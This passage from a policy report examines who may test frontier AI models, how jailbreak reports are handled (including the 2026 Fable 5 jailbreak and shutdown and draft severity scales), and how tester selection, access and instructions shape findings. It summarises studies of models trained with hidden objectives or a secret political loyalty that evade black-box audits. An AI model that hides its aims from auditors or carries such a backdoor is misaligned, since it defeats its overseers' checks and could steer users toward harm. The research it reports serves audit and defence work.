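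To identify a legitimate user, the developer might check an email address and an affiliation. To confirm a reason for access, it might also look at government ID, publications or conference talks. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those that companies use before selling made-to-order DNA.

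They warn that such measures often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They therefore suggest accepting a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated system to assess it. This flexibility would help honest outsiders, but a persuasive impostor could also use it to gain access. The framework is a proposal, and the interviews can't show how many impostors its checks would stop.

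Carter and Butchello also ask developers to accept peer review and the reproduction of results as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. People could then get access to check a developer's claims about the tool. Anthropic and OpenAI list no such purpose in their cyber schemes.

### Where the three testers land

The unaffiliated researcher could apply to Anthropic as an individual and might have Defense Access within two days. Their CVE credits would not get them the higher Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. Registering a one-person company wouldn't help, because Anthropic counts only credits in the firm's name, and the route for smaller firms requires two certified testers. OpenAI might admit the researcher to Daybreak Blue.

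Neither approval would permit the study the researcher wants to do, because both companies' usage policies still apply. The researcher could use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in other companies' software under those companies' bug bounty rules, but not to look for weaknesses in Claude's safeguards.

The penetration-testing firm fits Anthropic's scheme best. If it has no CVE credit or accreditation, two of its six staff need certificates. It must also buy an Enterprise or API plan, put the security controls in place and arrange background checks. Once approved for internal use, it needs the second approval for client work. Its clients may receive only finished results that its staff have reviewed, and may not prompt Claude themselves. The firm would also have to ask whether its clients allow Anthropic to retain data about their systems.

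OpenAI's rules are less clear for this firm. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they have explicit permission to test, which seems to include a client's. But its instructions for organisations exclude "externally offered security services". The firm should ask OpenAI before relying on Daybreak for paid work, and may have to go through the separate partner programme instead.

With the right approvals, the firm could use Claude to attack the software around the online shop's assistant, but not to jailbreak the model inside it.

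None of the schemes helps the university group, which has no security work to describe to Anthropic and no biology project to describe to OpenAI. No tier authorises the group to test how a model's own safeguards handle eating disorders or suicide.

Adding a higher tier wouldn't necessarily help, because testers can't learn whether a safeguard would have held once it has been relaxed. The group needs to test the model as the public uses it, with permission to provoke it and no risk of a ban. Relaxed safeguards are more useful for safety research into what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

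A biosecurity institute has a slightly better chance. The uses that OpenAI may approve in its biology scheme include "biosafety, biosecurity, and responsible-research activities". In its application, the institute could describe a test of the model's biology safeguards and argue that this is biosecurity work. Starting the test without OpenAI's express approval would be unwise. OpenAI has let the US and UK government institutes evaluate a cyber model's safeguards, but through direct arrangements that a university can't apply for.

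### What each credential proves

| Credential | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and a live selfie | The applicant is probably the person named on the document | What the person intends to do |
| Business registration | The organisation exists in law | That it does the work it describes |
| University or company affiliation | An institution has some connection with the applicant and may be able to discipline them | That it knows about or supports this project |
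| Stated purpose | What the applicant has committed to in writing | That the statement is true or complete |
| Certificate in offensive security | The holder passed an assessment of the relevant skills | Good judgement, or skill at finding harmful advice |
| CVE credit | The tester helped to find at least one real software fault | That the tester followed the rules every time, or understands AI models |
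| Publications | The applicant has done research that others can read | That the next project is safe |
| Client reference or test report | Someone probably hired the firm for similar work | That the firm reports findings its clients dislike |
| Security controls and background checks | The organisation has tried to keep out thieves and unsuitable staff | That its approved staff will use the access properly |

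An identity check can still discourage misuse even though it doesn't reveal intent. Someone who has shown a passport is easier to trace and can't open a new account as easily after a ban. The check is weakest against a person who has no criminal record, uses their own name and doesn't expect to be caught. It is also weak against someone who has taken over an approved account, so the companies combine it with account security and monitoring.

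Stated purpose is the only item in the table that concerns intent directly, but it is also the easiest to invent. Carter and Butchello suggest strengthening it by asking for grant documents or speaking to a colleague. These show that other people know about the project and would find it strange if the applicant did something else. A researcher with neither funding nor colleagues can't provide this evidence, even if the plan is honest.

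Evidence of skill can mislead in a different way, because it applies to a particular field. A tester who can break into a bank's network may not know how a frightened sixteen-year-old writes, and a psychologist who does know would have no certificate that Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access. This is reasonable for a scheme about hacking, but the same list of certificates would be a poor way for a developer to choose people to test its models for safety failures.

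None of these credentials shows that a tester is independent of the developer. A certified tester can work for the developer, depend on it for income or have signed an agreement not to publish. Independence matters little when a firm uses Claude to attack a client's network, because the client judges the result, but it matters much more when the firm reports on Claude itself. To judge the firm's independence, a reader would need to know who paid for the test, who chose the questions and whether the developer could stop publication. Neither company asks applicants to its cyber scheme for any of this information.

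## What happens to a reported failure, and does it matter who reports it?

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led to the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive personally told the US Treasury secretary about it. Most people who find a safety failure can report it only by email or web form, and they may never learn whether anyone read their report.

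### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

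Amazon's researchers soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the news spread. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

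Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order required the company to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was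 on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

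### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said the vulnerabilities in a demonstration of the technique were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. By the end of the month it had tested that last claim, and it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

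The government's public case relied heavily on who had made the report. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks described the source as a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), but it does not appear to have published the results.

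In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to resolve the matter, while a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first insisted "this is not a real issue". These accounts could both be true if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model but was willing to discuss a fix.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the report at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order hasty and misguided. She argued that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not stop it from doing so without making it worse at fixing bugs. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was not an obvious ally of Anthropic, but Anthropic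 had chosen to show her the report. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is not an independent check on it.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and the government has published nothing similar. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and outsiders can't repeat its comparison without Amazon's report. Officials also regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other model, and could reasonably have taken a minor jailbreak within days of the launch as a sign that a worse one might follow.

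Amazon's standing clearly helped its report reach the government, but its influence on the decision is harder to judge. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Senator Mark Warner asked in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns or something else" had driven the order. Amazon's call may have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted.

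Around the same time, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken through Fable 5's safety controls. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic replied within days that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers. Anthropic played down both this finding and Amazon's, but the government is known to have acted only on Amazon's. The comparison only suggests that it matters who reports a failure, because the two findings may not have been equally serious.

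### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
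- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

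The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise the assessor may not lower the calculated level but may raise it, for example if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

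Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have given attackers something no other tool could, so the jailbreak would have rated as more severe. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing and rate CJS-0, even though the model behaved the same way.

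By this logic, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same work. An official who believed that the jailbreak unlocked something unique to Mythos would give it a higher score for capability gain and might reach a much higher level. The scale clarifies the disagreement, but the two sides would still need to test the same technique on the same models to settle it.

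The reporter's standing affects the discoverability score. A technique scores 0 on this axis if finding it takes months of specialist work or if "a trusted reporter" keeps it confidential. The same jailbreak could therefore get a lower total, and perhaps a lower level, if Amazon reported it than if a stranger did. This is partly reasonable, since a reporter who keeps quiet does not spread the technique, but other people may find it on their own. The draft also gives the maximum score to techniques so easy to find that they are effectively public, so an easy technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret seems to qualify for both 0 and the maximum.

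Anthropic's explanation of this axis does not define a trusted reporter. A developer that rates the jailbreaks in its own models has an incentive to call the reporter trusted, because that lowers the score. An unaffiliated researcher who has spent eight years disclosing software flaws responsibly ought to qualify, but a developer could reserve the term for its business partners.

In June, Sacks cited the partner's credibility as a reason to believe that the danger was real, so the government's trust in the partner made the finding seem more serious. On the draft scale, by contrast, trust can only make a finding less serious, because it bears on whether the technique will spread. A developer could keep these two questions separate by first reproducing the jailbreak, which shows whether it works no matter who found it.

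The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a chatbot that encourages a teenager to fast would have no score on it. Anthropic has not published a similar scale for such harms alongside it.

### A standing process in government

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a proposal by Ben Hayum, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It also uses four axes, but they differ from Anthropic's.

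| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain over existing tools | "Unlocks": the severity of the content, and whether people could already get it elsewhere |
| How widely does the jailbreak work? | Breadth across targets and types of cyberattack | Universality, from a single prompt to several unrelated domains |
| How far can the attacker take it? | Ease of weaponization: the effort and skill an attack requires | Depth: whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent |
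| Who can get it? | Discoverability, which a trusted reporter's silence can reduce to 0 | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

CNAS's four axes apply to biological weapons as well as hacking, and none of them measures whether anyone trusts the reporter. The diffusion axis starts at a single sophisticated team, so a jailbreak known only to Amazon's researchers would still count as less serious than a published one. But that rating depends on how many people can use the technique, which an assessor can at least try to estimate. CNAS has no rule for combining the axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about what to do.

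The more important part of the proposal is a standing process for handling new reports. CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on other developers' models, rate the severity, share the information within government and authorise public disclosure. The government would then choose a response to match the rating, from asking the developer for a patch to cutting off public access. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

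If this process had existed in June, officials would have learned whether other models could do what Fable 5 did, the main point in dispute, before they decided on an export order. Jassy's access to the White House would also have mattered less if anyone could submit a report, but CNAS does not say who could. Its plan to have the government authorise disclosure would worry independent researchers, who might then need an agency's approval as well as the developer's cooperation before publishing. If the NSA did want the controls before Fable 5's release, Anthropic might not regard it as a neutral judge.

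Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government quickly when someone identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share its new safeguards for testing. A stranger's report could therefore reach officials through the company, but only if the company judged the jailbreak significant.

### Ordinary reporting

Anthropic announced a new HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on the day the government lifted the controls, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme's terms. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay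 for reports.

These terms are much more open than those of the earlier bounties for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's "express consent", and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of pressure after the shutdown, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this, although developers have good reason to be stricter about weapons instructions, which can't be patched once they are public. That would justify keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret, but would hardly justify concealing that a jailbreak existed after the developer has fixed it.

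A careful tester would still check whether the programme's terms authorise the search itself and whether Anthropic has adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research for the programme.

Outside such programmes, a report may get no answer. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products. These buttons provide no place to describe a jailbreak and do not confirm that anyone has received the report.

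Being well known seems to help a reporter get a hearing more reliably than it gets the failure fixed. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. He says developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. Both men are describing their own experiences, not survey results, and both want developers to change their rules.

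The university group would have a harder time than either of them, because it studies harmful advice. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors did not mention AI in their disclosure policies, and that another 39% either rejected reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involved harmful content. The survey included many companies that build products on other companies' models, so the figures are a poor guide to frontier developers' policies. They are more relevant to a tester who finds a failure in an online shop's assistant.

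### One report for every developer

The same jailbreak often works on several developers' models, but a report usually goes to only one company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that testers fill in a standard flaw report and that a new Disclosure Coordination Center send it to every affected organisation. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the plan. Testers would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they would also report how often they appear. The center would set a confidentiality period for sensitive flaws and handle developers' requests to extend it.

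A standard report would help people without a reputation the most. If a developer can reproduce a failure by following the steps in a report, the sender's identity matters less. Reporting how often a harmful output occurs would especially help the university group, since a developer can easily dismiss one bad reply to a distressed teenager as a fluke, but not two hundred in a thousand. But collecting those figures would put the group's account at risk.

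The 2026 system FLARE-AI puts much of this proposal into practice. A reporter must fill in only six fields and can add up to 30. The system produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests where to send it. Reporters can download the file without identifying themselves. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Anthropic's HackerOne form was one of them, though a developer might still match the prompts in a report to the account that sent them.

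FLARE-AI launched in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. One of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Experts there will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number, which could give an unaffiliated researcher who finds an AI flaw a credential that developers already recognise.

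Sharing a report with more organisations increases the risk that one of them will leak an unfixed jailbreak. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting the reporter choose who gets them.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also runs a voluntary agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to its *Progress Update*. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but sharing under a confidential agreement would leave little evidence, so developers may share more than outsiders can see. Still, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member can't count on the others hearing about it.

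### The same finding from a stranger

There is no public record of an unaffiliated tester reporting the same finding to Anthropic in the same week, so any account of how Anthropic would have handled such a report is inference.

The researcher would probably have emailed Anthropic, because the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks did not exist yet. They would already have broken the usage policy by searching for the jailbreak without authorisation. Anthropic would probably have called the finding minor, as it did Amazon's. It might well have left the safeguards unchanged, because it regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work and trained the new classifier only after the government stepped in. The researcher would have had no scheduled call with the White House, so an export order over their email is very hard to imagine.

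If Anthropic was right about the severity, this would have been the better outcome, because Fable 5 would have stayed online and defenders would have avoided the extra blocked requests that Moussouris complained about in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. If the government was right, a dangerous jailbreak would have stayed open because the person who found it was not important enough. Either way, the response would have depended on the reporter's connections as well as on the jailbreak.

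A researcher who made the same discovery after 1 July would have had a proper place to send it and could also have told OpenAI. Anthropic would probably have rated it CJS-0 on the draft scale, and the researcher could not have appealed to an independent body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside expert to hear such appeals. They also want developers to publish how often they overrule the expert, so that a company that kept underrating jailbreaks would damage its reputation.

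## How does the choice of testers shape which failures are found?

The failures that a round of testing finds depend on who the testers are, what they are allowed to see, and what the organiser asks them to look for. Credentials mostly concern who the testers are. Studies so far suggest the other two factors matter at least as much, though researchers have rarely separated their effects.

### Who the testers are

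*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people are better at finding failures that affect their own group. In it, 225 people attacked a language model in 8,360 conversations. Some of their tasks were to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. About half of those attacks came from members of that group. Separate participants then judged whether the model had broken the rule being tested.

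| | Members of the group | Other people | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |
| Conversations judged to break the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Conversations judged to break the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | No |

Belonging to the group made no clear difference to whether a tester could make the model fail, but it did affect whether a judge recognised hate speech. Members of the group objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other people were more easily satisfied by a disclaimer. For the two rules combined, the paper's text gives 45% against 30%, but its tables give 45% against 38% or 39%, so the smaller gap is safer to quote.

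All the participants lived in the United States and wrote in English, and the conversations date from January 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The difference between judges is more likely to last, because it comes from the people judging. It also affects which failures get reported, since people don't report failures they don't recognise.

More recent work shows that testers can draw on their own lives to find failures. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as inferior to graduates of the capital's leading universities. In 45-minute sessions, mostly with ChatGPT, the participants made 82 attempts to draw out the stereotype and rated 52 of them successful. One participant, a private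 tutor, used colleagues' remarks about parents who want tutors only from prestigious universities to create a scenario that a developer's staff in California would be unlikely to think of.

The participants graded their own success, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that other testers would have found less. It does show that participants' distress rose sharply, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, a sensible precaution that may exclude some of the people who know the harm best. The university group would face the same dilemma if it recruited former patients to test how a model talks about eating disorders. Anyone who repeated the Korean study today might also break OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing.

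For some subjects, formal expertise matters more than personal experience. Most people can't tell whether a plausible method for making a nerve agent would work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings differed by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous content in different words, and concludes that the raters were responding to the wording rather than the danger. This is a good reason to have qualified people judge the results in biology or chemistry, even if others search for the failures.

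A tester's profession also affects which part of a system they attack. In the literature review that Sinha and colleagues cite, all 99 papers on AI red teams described exploiting an AI component, and none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams did. Commercial firms rarely publish their work, so published papers are an imperfect record of practice. Still, they suggest that the penetration-testing firm would be more likely to find an exposed customer database behind the online shop's assistant than a pattern of dangerous advice from the assistant.

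*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses outside testers. The best mix of testers may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities because they know the early test results, so the company usually decides which risks to examine before it chooses the testers. The testers can then narrow or widen those priorities.

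Selection can also make testers more alike. When Anthropic recruited people to attack its new classifiers, it asked applicants how much jailbreaking experience they had. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it invited 405 people, most of whom had some. Testers who learned from the same examples may try the same attacks and miss others that a newcomer might try.

### What testers may see

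A tester with an ordinary account has black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares this with three other kinds of access.

| Access | What the tester can use | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers | Shows how the system behaves |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Guides the search for failures |
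| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, with the ability to retrain it | Can reveal hidden abilities and the causes of a failure |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Helps the tester choose tests and trace a failure to its source |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. If a request fails, they may not know whether the filter or the model stopped it, or whether the model would be dangerous without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

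Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access. But later experiments have supported the researchers' main claim, at least for models that hide something.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three teams succeeded. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and the team without access to the data failed. That one failure is weak evidence that access to the data mattered, because the team might have failed anyway. But *AuditBench* also describes a separate exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately hiding their abilities.

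Another experiment changed only what the testers knew. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of a small open-weight model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then tried five black-box techniques to expose the loyalty.

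When the researchers knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, the techniques detected it 0% of the time. Knowing what kind of conversation would trigger it did not help. When they used the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one of the models, and many others still never worked. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the planted examples, though less precisely when they were rare. These were small models with an artificial fault, and each technique used only ten scripted prompts, so the percentages would not carry over to a frontier model, but the experiment shows that one piece of information can help testers more than a lot of questioning.

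Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can't rule out hidden objectives or deception, because if a model hides an aim whenever someone tests it, its answers will look the same as those of a model with no such aim. They want outside evaluators to examine models' internal workings too, although they acknowledge that the methods for doing so are still immature. They accept that tests of behaviour are enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a particular ability.

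The unaffiliated researcher and the university group, who both lack inside access, ask questions of this second kind. The researcher wants to know whether a safeguard fails, and the group wants to know how a model answers distressed people. Both could find out with an ordinary account if the developer let them keep it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The version of the model also matters. Ahmad and colleagues explain that an early version without safeguards can show what a model can do, but not how safe the finished product will be. Testers learn most about the real safeguards from the released product, but by then the public is already using it.

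### What government testers found with more information

Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute much more than an ordinary account. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company listed what they received:

- early versions of its classifiers, before release
- versions of its models with no safeguards, full safeguards and levels in between
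- documents that explained how the safeguards worked, where they were known to be weak and exactly what they should block
- the classifiers' scores, as the testers worked

The testers found several universal jailbreaks, some before release and some after. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

Anthropic concluded that the extra information let testers focus on likely weak points instead of "searching blindly". It also valued the length of the work, and thought that speaking to the testers every day at critical times helped them find complicated faults that a single evaluation might miss. It still wanted public bug bounties, which bring in more varied reports from more people.

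These lessons are plausible, but the evidence can't show how much the extra information mattered. The government testers also had national-security expertise and plenty of time, and Anthropic did not compare them with a similar team that had only ordinary access. It is also unclear how an experienced bug hunter would have done with the same documents. Finally, Anthropic chose which findings to describe.

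Long expert testing can still leave something for newcomers to find, as Amazon's researchers showed with Claude Fable 5.

### What testers are asked to look for

Instructions to testers vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed and defined categories of harm.

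To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name different harms in more or less detail. They gave each version to an AI tester, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. On average, changing the harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under test. Both averages are rough because the experiment covered only three kinds of harm and five models.

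More detailed instructions often made the tester less successful. With one heavily guarded model, 14% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they named something more specific. But for psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14% when they didn't. The comparison involving examples is less reliable because the instructions with examples also differed in other ways.

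Human testers may respond differently to instructions, and one AI model judged all the results. But Feffer and colleagues conclude that when an exercise finds few failures of a certain kind, this may reflect the instructions as well as the model, and that should hold for human testers too. An exercise can't show that a model is free of a harm that nobody told the testers to look for.

The need for permission also limited this study. The researchers repeated their experiments on one company's frontier model, which they were authorised to access. They asked several other companies for permission to test closed models but got no reply, so they left those models out.

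People still shape which failures are found when testing is automated, because someone has to decide what the tester should look for. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated tester outperformed human red teamers on average, but cautions that this does not make it universally better.

### Where testers look and what users notice

Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of their own conversations with those from two earlier exercises, an Anthropic study published in 2022 and a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. They also included conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because a model did something undesirable. The percentages below come from their counts.

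| Topic | Anthropic's testers | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and malicious requests | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Racism, sexism and other group hate | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |

The STAR testers mostly covered hate and stereotypes because their instructions told them to. Anthropic's testers had much more freedom, yet over a third of their conversations concerned crime or malicious requests. Freedom therefore doesn't guarantee that testers will cover a wider range of harms, since they may choose the ones that come to mind most easily.

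Almost a third of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, which the three exercises barely touched. Many of these conversations were probably not safety failures, since users also flag things like unhelpful refusals. User complaints would also be a poor way to find out whether a model can design a weapon, because ordinary users rarely ask for help with one. But bad advice can harm people who act on it, and none of the exercises spent much time looking for it.

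Current schemes narrow the search further because they concentrate on cyberattacks and biological and other weapons. Testers with skills in those fields can get funding, permission and someone to read their reports, while a psychologist may get none of these.

Outsiders appear to do much of the published work on other harms. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and offensive content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias had also declined over time. One interviewee at a company said of bias, "it's something we downplay," and blamed the political climate.

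The comparison favours outside studies because Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its tests for bias in detail. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not how good it was or how many failures it found. Still, the researchers left out joint evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because these covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. This suggests that evaluators invited by developers study catastrophic risks, while people with ordinary access study most of the rest.

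Some evidence about outside specialists comes from individual cases. The film artist Reid Southen discovered that Midjourney's images closely matched film frames. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals who joined a red team identified serious clinical risks that the technical team had overlooked. Such cases show that specialists can notice what others miss, but not how often this happens, because tests that find nothing are rarely published.

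### A model of a mixed team

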